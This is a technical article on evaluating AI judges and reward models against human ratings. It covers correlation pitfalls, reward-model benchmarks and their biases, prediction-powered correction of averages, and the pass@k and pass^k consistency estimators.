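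Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. If the same version of GPT-5 produced both the scores and the labels, a pooled correlation of 0.47 is surprisingly low, especially as GPT-5.2 reached 0.87. In a pilot with 40 prompts, Landesberg found that GPT-5 recovered 79.8% of the possible gain, compared with 21% in the main test. Judging by the main test's margin of error, that gap is much too large to be chance. The 21% is therefore a poor guide to how well GPT-5 can choose between answers, let alone how well it matches people.

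The gap between pooled and within-prompt correlation doesn't depend on these labels. Landesberg also tested a judge on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, labelled as correct or incorrect. The pooled correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%. The gap was smaller in this test because 70% of the variance in correctness was between answers to the same problem.

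The test closest to human ratings used 300 prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which human annotators scored the answers. With two answers per prompt, the within-prompt correlation was 0.62 and recovery was 49.5%. These results are much better than those in the main test, but this was a small check in an appendix.

Only one test used several fresh answers from a single model, as in ordinary best-of-N. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini judged them. The reference labels again came from an AI model, GPT-5.2. The pooled correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and recovery was only 2.2%, though with 24 prompts the true recovery could be much higher.

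### Does comparing answers directly help?

Direct comparison removed most of the ties on Landesberg's 7,000 matched pairs and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Among the pairs the judge had scored equally although the labels differed, direct comparison almost always produced a winner, and 78.5% of those winners were right. The judge could therefore often distinguish answers that it had scored the same. The 61.2% is somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs included the deliberately unhelpful answer.

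The results for four answers are mixed. In one analysis, Landesberg combined whatever pairwise verdicts were available for each prompt, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. But almost no prompt had verdicts for all six possible pairs. When the judges did compare all six, they did worse than with separate scores:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
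| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, but they provide no evidence that the gain on single pairs carries over to choosing among four.

AI judges have trouble detecting small differences in quality, even when one answer is known to be better. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on research agents, which search for information and write a report. It paired agent runs and reports with copies that contained one deliberate flaw, such as a misused source. Two annotators confirmed each flaw. None of the 14 judges gave the original a higher score in more than 55% of pairs, whether the flaw was in the reasoning, the use of tools or the final report. Equal scores counted as failures, so 50% is not the chance level. Qwen3-32B never scored the original higher when the flaw was in the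 reasoning, most likely because it gave both versions the same score.

### Comparing the scores with many human raters

Jiang and colleagues tested whether automatic scores match direct human ratings of answers, though their study is better known for finding that different models give similar answers. They used 50 open-ended prompts with 15 answers each, and each of the 750 answers received 25 ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. For another 10 pairs of answers per prompt, 25 people said which answer was better and whether the difference was large or slight, or called the two similar. In total, 2,296 people gave 18,750 ratings and 12,500 pairwise labels.

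The researchers pooled many models' answers to each prompt, sorted them into 15 clusters, and took one answer from each cluster, so the 15 answers were not repeated draws from one model. Answers from a single model would probably vary less, which would make them harder to rank.

The researchers compared the human averages with three kinds of automatic score:

- Perplexity, from 56 language models. It measures how unlikely a model finds the text of an answer, and the researchers counted low perplexity as a sign of quality.
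- Reward scores, from six reward models that did well on RewardBench.
- Ratings from four AI judges. These were really two models, GPT-4o and Prometheus, each with two rubrics. One asked about overall quality, and the other about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

The table gives the average correlation for each kind of score. The subsets of similar quality contain the 40% of answers whose human ratings are closest together, either among the answers to each prompt or among all answers.

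| Answers | Perplexity | Reward models | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.361 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| Similar quality, chosen within each prompt | 0.341 | 0.300 | 0.226 |
| Similar quality, chosen across all prompts | 0.149 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| The 30 with most disagreement among raters | −0.108 | −0.073 | 0.070 |

Individual models differed widely. Over all 750 answers, the best reward model reached 0.46 and the worst 0.08. GPT-4o reached 0.43 with the rubric for overall quality. On average, perplexity did slightly better than the models built or prompted to judge quality.

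These correlations are labeled Pearson in the paper's text but Spearman in its captions. The two can differ widely when a few answers are very bad, as the metaphors show, so it is unclear how much such answers affect the reported values.

All the correlations in the table are also pooled across prompts, including the ones for subsets chosen within each prompt, so they may partly reflect which prompts got better answers. For reward models, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores may also distort the correlations.

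The pairwise labels avoid both problems, because subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt removes everything the answers share. Across all 500 pairs, the correlation between the difference in reward scores and the difference in human preference ranged from 0.05 to 0.40, with an average of 0.20. GPT-4o's highest correlation was 0.24. The perplexity scores did better, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.46.

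These low figures are the most direct evidence so far on whether automatic scores rank answers to the same prompt as people do. If the differences followed a normal distribution, the reward model would give the higher score to the answer people preferred in about 56% of pairs at a correlation of 0.20, and in 63% at a correlation of 0.40.

### A narrower range lowers any correlation

Jiang and colleagues conclude that automatic scores match human ratings less well when the answers are similar in quality. They suggest this is because models usually learn from answers that differ more clearly. But a narrower range of quality lowers the correlation between scores and ratings, as it does the intraclass correlation, even if the models judge each answer just as well. Dropping F from the metaphors lowered the correlation from 0.94 to −0.10 without changing any of the other scores.

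Statisticians call this range restriction, and we can estimate how large it should be. Suppose automatic scores rise in a straight line with human ratings, with the same scatter around the line everywhere. If the standard deviation of the human ratings shrinks to a fraction u of its former value, the correlation r becomes

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Halving the spread of the ratings, for example, lowers a correlation of 0.33 to 0.17.

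If the human ratings follow a normal distribution, keeping the middle 80%, 60% or 40% of answers leaves 66%, 46% or 30% of the original standard deviation. The next table compares the formula's predicted correlations with those Jiang and colleagues report for the subsets chosen across all prompts.

| Share of answers kept | Reward models: reported | Predicted | AI judges: reported | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
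| 80% | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The narrower range accounts for nearly all of the drop. At 80%, the reported correlations are a bit lower than predicted, possibly because the first answers removed include a few very bad ones, like F, that had raised the correlation. The perplexity correlations fell no more than the formula predicts at any of the three sizes.

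The subsets chosen within each prompt also fit this explanation. In these subsets, answers to the same prompt have similar human ratings, but ratings can still differ between prompts, so the overall range stays wider. The reward models' correlation fell only from 0.33 to 0.30. Since ratings varied little within prompts, most of that 0.30 probably comes from differences between prompts. Jiang and colleagues say their findings hold for all the ways of choosing similar answers, but the drop in correlation is small or absent in most of the subsets chosen within prompts.

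Range restriction also affects the subsets with high disagreement. For single answers, the researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is highest when raters spread evenly over the five ratings. Evenly spread ratings average 3, and an answer can average 4.8 only if nearly all its ratings are 5. Selecting high-entropy answers therefore favours those with average ratings near the middle of the scale.

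For pairs, the measure of disagreement was

1 − (larger camp + ½ × ties) / all raters

where the larger camp is the number of raters who preferred the more popular answer. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the raters split evenly, and the average preference is then close to zero. It also equals 0.5 when all 25 raters call the two answers similar, which is perfect agreement. So the pairs with "high disagreement" are largely pairs that people, on average, found about equal. Among the 65% of pairs that scored highest on this measure, GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.24 to 0.03 and the best reward model's from 0.40 to 0.17.

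The result for single answers also depends on the measure of disagreement. When the researchers chose the 30 answers where the most raters gave something other than the most common rating, the reward models' average correlation was 0.378, slightly higher than for the full set. With only 30 answers, a correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.35, so both this figure and the −0.073 in the earlier table are too imprecise to tell us much.

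### Noisy human averages set a ceiling

Even an average of 25 ratings would come out differently with another 25 people. This limits how high a correlation can get. If R_S and R_H are the reliabilities of the automatic and human scores, meaning the share of each one's variance that isn't random error, then

r_observed = r_true × √(R_S × R_H)

A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so R_S is 1 and the ceiling is √R_H. For an average of k ratings,

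R_H = σ²_answers / (σ²_answers + σ²_raters / k)

where σ_answers is the standard deviation of the answers' true average ratings and σ_raters is the standard deviation of individual ratings of the same answer. Suppose σ_raters is 1 point and k is 25. If the answers' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, R_H is 0.86 and the ceiling is 0.93. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, R_H is 0.5, and even a perfect reward model could not be expected to exceed 0.71.

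The five on-topic metaphors have human means between 3.8 and 4.0. With 25 raters who vary this much, each mean has a standard error of 0.2, as large as the whole range. Another panel could easily put the five in a different order, so failing to match this order is little evidence against a reward model. The standard error grows as raters disagree more. When ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5, σ_raters is 1.41 and the standard error rises to 0.28.

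Jiang and colleagues do not adjust their correlations for noise or for the narrower range. Their extra checks change how they choose the subsets, so both effects remain. The predictions in the table above start from the observed correlations, so they already allow for noise in the human ratings. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a later critique, challenges the paper's evidence that models' answers are alike, which is a separate question from how well scores match ratings.

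### Which findings hold up

The correlations therefore don't show that reward models and AI judges are especially weak at judging answers of similar quality. They also can't show a related fault described by Jiang and colleagues, that reward models give very different scores to answers people like equally. If people liked a set of answers equally, no score could correlate with their preferences. A test for this fault would compare the score gaps between equally liked answers with the gaps between answers that people clearly rank. The reward model in the metaphor example has this fault, because it leaves a gap between its scores for the rivers and for the other two metaphors.

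The low correlations on the full set are credible, especially the average of 0.20 for reward models on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The full set was not restricted to a narrow range, and noise is unlikely to explain such a low figure. Even if noise limited the highest possible correlation to 0.71, correcting for it would raise 0.20 to only 0.28. However, the models are older, with judges that included GPT-4o from November 2024, and newer models may do better.

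Whatever causes the drop among similar answers, it means that the reward model's ranking is a poor guide to which answer people would prefer when all the answers in a pool are about equally good. A wrong choice among such answers lowers quality only slightly.

People also disagree with one another about open-ended answers, so it is harder to say whether 0.33 or 0.20 is low for a judge. A useful comparison would be the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of the other 24. If we assume, as above, a standard deviation of 0.5 between answers and 1 between raters, that correlation would be about 0.41. The best reward model, at 0.46, would then be slightly better than a single human rater, and the average reward model, at 0.33, somewhat worse. Jiang and colleagues released the individual ratings, so anyone could calculate the actual correlation, ideally within each prompt.

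## Does a high benchmark score show that a reward model can replace human raters?

A team with no human ratings of its own answers will probably choose a reward model by its benchmark score. A benchmark contains prompts, each with several answers, one of which the benchmark's makers have marked as best. The score is usually the share of prompts on which the reward model ranks that answer first. A high score is evidence that the model can replace human raters only if those raters would have picked the same answers, and if the benchmark's answers resemble those the model will score later.

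### What benchmarks count as correct

*RewardBench*, an early and widely used benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, tests whether a reward model scores a preferred answer above a rejected one, so guessing yields 50%. The best models eventually came close to the maximum. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists a score of 95.0 for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. It also mentions that a revised version of another model's training data left out 4,957 pairs because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. A model trained on a benchmark's prompts can score well without being good at judging new answers.

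*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) is a harder successor to the original RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. In all but one small part, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model must score the good one highest, so guessing yields 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. INF-ORM, for instance, fell from 95.0 to 76.5.

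The new format explains some of that drop. A model that wins 95% of single comparisons would win three in a row 86% of the time if the results were independent. The actual figure would be higher, because a good answer that beats one bad answer is more likely to beat the others. The format therefore accounts for at most half of INF-ORM's drop, and the rest comes from harder material.

Each part of RewardBench 2 has its own definition of a correct answer.

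| Part | Prompts | What makes an answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models independently call it accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | It matches the majority result, and the researchers checked it by hand |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o, using a rubric, finds that it rightly declines the request |
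| Focus | 495 | It answers the real prompt, while the bad answers respond to an altered one |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several right answers that the researchers verified |

None of these definitions involves a panel of people rating answers. Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided such ratings because people's preferences are subjective, unlike factual errors. A high score therefore shows that a reward model can spot errors and off-topic answers, but it gives little evidence of whether the model would rank five acceptable metaphors as readers do.

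The Ties part comes closest to addressing that question. It uses prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The reward model in the metaphor example would pass, even though it scores rivers higher than thieves. Its scores for the five on-topic metaphors span 1.1 points, and the lowest is 2.5 points above the off-topic answer.

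Other benchmarks use an AI judge's scores as the standard. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) treats the answer GPT-4 scored higher as the better one. On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. A reward model could get a perfect score on such a benchmark and still disagree with people on about a quarter of the pairs.

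One half of Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, tests judges against human votes, and the other half uses questions with checkable answers. The votes come from 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena. Leaving out ties, the best single judge, GPT-4o, matched 67.7% of the votes, the best dedicated reward model matched 66.6%, and a combination of several judges matched 68.6%. Each vote is one person's opinion, and people often disagree. The labelers for InstructGPT agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Even so, the same combination of judges ranked the 20 chatbots in almost the same order as the voters, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

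### Do benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is?

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 predicts how well it does at best-of-N, which means picking the best of several answers. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one answer per prompt. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with how well their picks did on the seven tests.

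That is strong evidence that the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones, at least on tasks like these. Six of the seven tests check things such as whether the mathematics is correct, the code works or the instructions were followed. The seventh, AlpacaEval 2, uses an AI judge, and none of the seven uses fresh human ratings.

The 113 models also varied widely in quality, which raises the correlation. If a team compares only good reward models, and their scores vary 30% as much, the correlation would fall from 0.87 to 0.47 under the formula for range restriction. A difference of two or three points between leading models is therefore a weak reason to prefer one of them.

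The researchers got a different result for reinforcement learning. They trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, an algorithm that repeatedly draws answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of similar quality.

Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped, mainly when the reward model and the language model came from different starting models, and to a lesser extent when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues recommend copying a top model's training recipe instead of using the model itself. PPO and best-of-N need different things from a reward model, because best-of-N only picks from existing answers, while PPO changes which answers the language model writes and can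 lead it to write answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

Frick and colleagues had already tested directly whether benchmark scores match human opinion. They selected nine popular reward models that did well on the first RewardBench. Each scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to favour the top-scored answer over a randomly chosen lower-scored one. Chatbot Arena users then compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

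The best of the nine reward models raised the model's Arena score from 1178 to 1216, which means users would prefer the new version to the original in about 55% of comparisons. With four others, the score ended slightly lower than it started, though within the margin of error. Of the nine, the reward models that scored higher on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse results.

The new benchmark did better, with a 0.77 correlation with the votes. The best predictor was the share of individual human choices that a reward model matched, while how well it ranked the 20 chatbots predicted almost nothing. But with only nine models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many metrics, which makes the best one look stronger than it is.

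A benchmark also has to cover the subject being rated. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of cultural knowledge and values in ten languages. Scores on this test predicted results on other cultural tasks, both for best-of-16 and reinforcement learning, while scores on a translated version of RewardBench barely predicted them. By the same logic, a team that collects metaphors would need a benchmark that includes creative writing.

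### Current top scores

When RewardBench 2 came out, the AI judge Gemini 2.5 Flash had the top score, 77.2. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) names Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the later leader, and *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that model's score as 84.1. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice small errors despite differences in style, a version of the same model trained on 40 million pairs averages 96.0, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

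Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves out the Ties part and sets aside 500 prompts for developing its method. Fein and colleagues report a gap of only about five points between first and fifth place on the leaderboard.

### Can reward models follow different preferences?

Most benchmarks assume that one answer is best for everyone, but *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) does not. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four prompts, each designed to make a different answer the best one. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for the terse, formal answer, while a request to explain it at a workshop for teenagers calls for the casual, wordy one.

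This design gives no advantage to a reward model that favors the same kind of answer whatever the prompt. Each of the four answers is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a model that always preferred the longer answer would get exactly 50% of the pairwise comparisons right and rank the right answer first exactly 25% of the time.

The best of 24 models did better than that, but not by a wide margin. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B won 70.0% of pairs and ranked the right answer first in 49.2% of cases. A much larger general model, Qwen3-235B, did about as well when it ranked all four answers at once, with 69.8% and 49.3%. The leader on RewardBench 2 was slightly worse than its smaller-scoring sibling:

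| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RMGAP, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 68.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 70.0 |

Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of every prompt and counted how often all three wordings led to the same ranking of the four answers. The Skywork model's rankings matched in 58.0% of cases and Qwen3-235B's in only 16.3%. The test is strict because it counts a swap between third and fourth place as a failure, even though such a swap would not affect best-of-N. But a model that ignored the prompt would score 100%.

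There is no human result to compare these figures with. Language models wrote the prompts and answers and did most of the quality control, and the researchers inspected a fifth of the data. A score of 49% would be a serious failure if people matched answers to prompts correctly 95% of the time, but fairly good if they did so 60% of the time.

### What raises a score besides quality

RMGAP gives reward models explicit instructions about style. Prompts usually contain none, and a reward model may then favour certain styles by default. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people share these preferences by changing one feature of an answer at a time.

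The researchers started with 100 questions for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. These two rewrites formed the final pair, so traces of the rewriting should not favour either one. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges.

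The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. For jargon and vagueness, the rate was above 50%, which is worse than chance. For lists, it was only about 15%. The models chose the list 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked the lists too, so a strong preference for a feature is a fault only where people don't share it. The AI judges preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

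The 39.4% was measured on pairs built to expose these preferences, so it is not an error rate for ordinary answers. It may also be somewhat too high, because participants could call a pair a tie, but the formula counts any pair without a majority for the altered answer as a preference for the plain one. A reward model that chose the altered answer in a tied pair would therefore count as wrong.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. A reward model can turn a slight preference like this into a strong one. Across the test pairs, the strength of a feature had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's.

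The researchers then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The models' rate of conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about 4 points each for lists and flattery, where the training overcorrected. The average score on the first RewardBench hardly changed, so a benchmark score can stay nearly the same while a reward model's agreement with people changes considerably.

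Fein and colleagues found a similar overcorrection for length. On school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct answer of 171 words, and then with a 477-word version of the same correct answer. An older reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, trained on data meant to remove the bias towards length, did so less often when it was long, and so sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A researcher who assumes that every reward model favours long answers could make these newer models worse by penalising length further.

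On RM-Bench, however, the best reward models are now less easily misled by formatting. The benchmark's hard cases pair a correct answer in a plain style with a wrong one in a more elaborate style. An older model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, scored 88.9% on the easy cases and 42.1% on the hard ones. The best current model scores 97.6% and 93.5%.

Other faults persist in strong models. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. On questions they otherwise got right, the models favored a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 31% for the leader on RewardBench 2.

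Reward models may also favour the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each of 4,800 chatbot answers was under each of ten language models, then subtracted the median for the other models. The difference shows whether an answer is typical of one model in particular rather than of text in general. The absolute correlation between this difference and the reward averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model.

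These correlations don't prove that style causes the higher reward. A capable model may assign higher probability to good answers than weaker models do, in which case the higher reward would reflect quality. The answers also belong to 2,400 different prompts, so differences between prompts may contribute to the correlations. The result is still a reason for caution when using a reward model to compare answers from several model families, especially if the reward model belongs to one of them.

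### Correcting an average with human ratings

A researcher who needs only an average can correct for such biases without identifying them, using the method from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). The judge scores a large set of answers, and both people and the judge score a small random sample from the same source. The researcher then subtracts the judge's average error on the sample from its average score on the large set.

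Suppose a judge passes 72% of 1,000 answers. People rate another 100, with these results:

| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 59 | 11 | 70 |
| Judge: fail | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The judge wrongly passes 11 answers and wrongly fails 5, so its pass rate is 6 points too high. The corrected rate is 72% − 6% = 66%. The judge's pass rate was 2 points higher on the large set than on the small one, so adding 2 points to the human pass rate of 64% gives the same result.

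*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of this estimate. With p for the judge's pass rate on n answers, and d for the share of the m human-rated answers on which judge and people disagree, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m )

where b is the judge's average error. Here that is √(0.72 × 0.28/1,000 + (0.16 − 0.0036)/100) = √(0.00020 + 0.00156) = 0.042. The 100 human ratings alone would give √(0.64 × 0.36/100) = 0.048.

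Adding 1,000 automatic verdicts therefore reduces the standard error by only about an eighth, as much as 30 more human ratings would. The reduction is small because 89% of the remaining variance comes from the 100 ratings that measure the judge's error. Even with a million automatic verdicts, the standard error would be 0.040. To reduce it substantially, the researcher needs either more human ratings or a judge that disagrees with people less often.

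The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 74%, so it includes the uncorrected 72%. The 100 ratings are too few to show that this judge is lenient. If both kinds of mistake were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would occur about 21% of the time. The interval is also approximate, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this type of error bar with fewer than a few hundred items.

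If the judge is inaccurate, the correction can make the estimate less precise than one from the human votes alone. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people prefer one model to another, and the true answer is 50%. The judge matches 68% of votes, like the best judges in Frick and colleagues' test. If its mistakes are balanced, the standard error with 100 human votes is at least √(0.32/100) = 0.057, compared with 0.050 from the votes alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving less accurate judges less weight. In the earlier example with 66%, the best weight is about 0.61, so the estimate becomes 64% + 0.61 × 2% = 65.2%, and the standard error falls to 0.038.

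The correction matters most when a bias affects two conditions differently. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example in which a student tests a setting that makes a chatbot write more plainly. Plain answers are shorter and the judge favours longer answers, so its scores show no improvement. Human ratings of a random sample show how far off the judge's scores are in each condition, and after the correction the plain setting scores higher. This works only if the sample is random and the human ratings are good. If people rated only the answers that looked suspicious, the measured error would not apply to the rest.

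### Answers to the same prompt are not independent

The formula above assumes that answers are independent, but answers to an easy prompt tend to pass together and answers to a hard one tend to fail together. Ten answers to one prompt therefore give a less precise estimate of the average than one answer to each of ten prompts. With k answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between verdicts on answers to the same prompt, the variance of the average is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be if the verdicts were independent. The same expression was used to calculate that Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent votes.

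Suppose the 1,000 answers are ten answers to each of 100 prompts, and ρ is 0.5. The factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 answers carry as much information as 182 independent ones. Even if the 100 human-rated answers all come from different prompts, the standard error of the corrected rate rises from 0.042 to 0.052, which is worse than the 0.048 from the human ratings alone. The weighting from *PPI++* would reduce it to about 0.041, if the weight is calculated to account for the grouping.

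Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating all answers to a prompt as one group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) worked out the method for language models. According to *evalci* (2026), a software package that implements the method, Miller found that clustered errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. In Landesberg's mathematics test, with 32 answers per problem and about 30% of the variance between problems, clustering would multiply the variance of the average score by 10.3 and its standard error by 3.2.

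The same applies to the human ratings. Rating ten answers to each of ten prompts gives information mostly about those ten prompts, so it is better to spread the 100 ratings over 100 prompts. Some quantities describe a whole pool of answers, such as the share of good answers among the five with the highest scores. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the correction to a similar case in web search, where people rate single documents but the measure describes all the results for a query.

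### Why this doesn't fix the choice of a single answer

The 6 points are a constant, so they don't affect which answer best-of-N picks. The 100 ratings show that the judge is wrong about 16% of the time, but they don't show which of the other 1,000 verdicts are wrong.

The correction can even give the wrong average for the chosen answers. Suppose a system always returns an answer that the judge passes. The judge's pass rate for these answers is 100%, and subtracting its average error of 6 points gives 94%. But people passed only 59 (84%) of the 70 human-rated answers that the judge passed. Choosing by the judge's verdict includes answers it overrates and leaves out those it underrates. To estimate the quality of best-of-N, people therefore need to rate a random sample of the answers it returns.

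A correction that depends on the answer, such as a penalty for length, can change how answers to the same prompt are ranked. Fein and colleagues point out that developers usually tune such penalties on answers pooled across prompts, so the penalties may not improve the choice among answers to a single prompt. Their method removes the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones. In a test with 64 answers to each mathematics problem, it cut the average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of chosen answers that were correct rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

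## How is the consistency of repeated answers measured?

Consistency, whether in content or in success, is easiest to measure when the answers are short and can be checked against an answer key. For example, a model asked "What is the capital of Kenya?" ten times might answer Nairobi seven times and Mombasa three times.

The modal share is the share of the pool that gives the most common answer, here 0.70. Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of answers that match. With n answers in total, m_g of them giving answer g, it is

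pairwise agreement = Σ m_g(m_g − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The seven Nairobi answers form 21 matching pairs and the three Mombasa answers form 3, out of 45 pairs, so pairwise agreement is 0.53. If the three wrong answers had been Mombasa, Kisumu and Nakuru, the modal share would still be 0.70, but pairwise agreement would fall to 0.47. Neither measure depends on which answer is right, so seven Mombasa answers and three Nairobi answers would also give 0.70 and 0.53.

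Pairwise agreement is an unbiased estimate of the chance that two new answers would match. The modal share, which is the fraction of answers that match the most common one, tends to be too high when there are few answers. For example, a model that never repeated itself would have a modal share of 0.10 with ten answers and 0.01 with a hundred.

### The chance that one answer succeeds, or that all do

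If a key or a program can mark each answer right or wrong, researchers can measure consistency in success. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k are right. If each answer has a chance p of being right,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Putting the observed success rate into these formulas is simple but gives biased estimates. With 7 successes in 10 and k = 3, it gives 0.97 for pass@k and 0.34 for pass^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this method underestimates pass@k on average, and that the gap doesn't fully close even when the number of answers is more than five times k. The method also overestimates pass^k on average, because its overestimates are larger than its underestimates. If the true rate is 0.7, a pool with nine successes gives 0.73, which is 0.39 too high, while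 a pool with five gives 0.13, which is 0.22 too low.

The unbiased estimators count sets of answers instead. With c right answers among n, and C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k answers from n, they are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Ten answers can be grouped into 120 different sets of three. If seven of the answers are right, one set is entirely wrong and 35 are entirely right, so pass@3 is 119/120 = 0.99 and pass^3 is 35/120 = 0.29. The 2021 paper introduced the estimator for pass@k, and *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k and its estimator.

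These estimators are unbiased because any three of ten independent answers are themselves three independent answers. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves the result for pass@k in this way and shows that no unbiased estimator exists if n is smaller than k. The same must be true of pass^k, since swapping right and wrong turns one measure into the other. An unbiased estimate for k = 20 therefore requires at least 20 answers.

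An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If the true success rate is 70%, an estimate from ten answers has a standard error of about 0.05 for pass@3 and 0.22 for pass^3. These measures are therefore more useful averaged over many prompts than for a single prompt.

### Why the two measures move apart

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. At k = 1, both equal the success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, except on prompts that the model always or never gets right. At a success rate of 70%, for example, pass@k is 0.99999 and pass^k is 0.03 by k = 10.

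The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 shows how a model's successes are spread over the prompts. Suppose two models are each right half the time. One always succeeds on half the prompts and always fails on the rest, so its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 0.50. The other has a 50% chance of success on every prompt, so its pass@3 is 0.875 and its pass^3 is 0.125.

Real models differ in the same way. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Each model tried each task 20 times, and a program checked whether the company's records ended up in the right state. The table shows four of the models.

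| Model | Average success | Tasks never passed | Passed sometimes | Passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra had the same outcome in all 20 attempts on 75% of the tasks, while Kimi did on 20%. Kimi would be better for someone who can recognise a success and retry after a failure. Astra would be better if every attempt takes effect immediately, as when issuing a refund.

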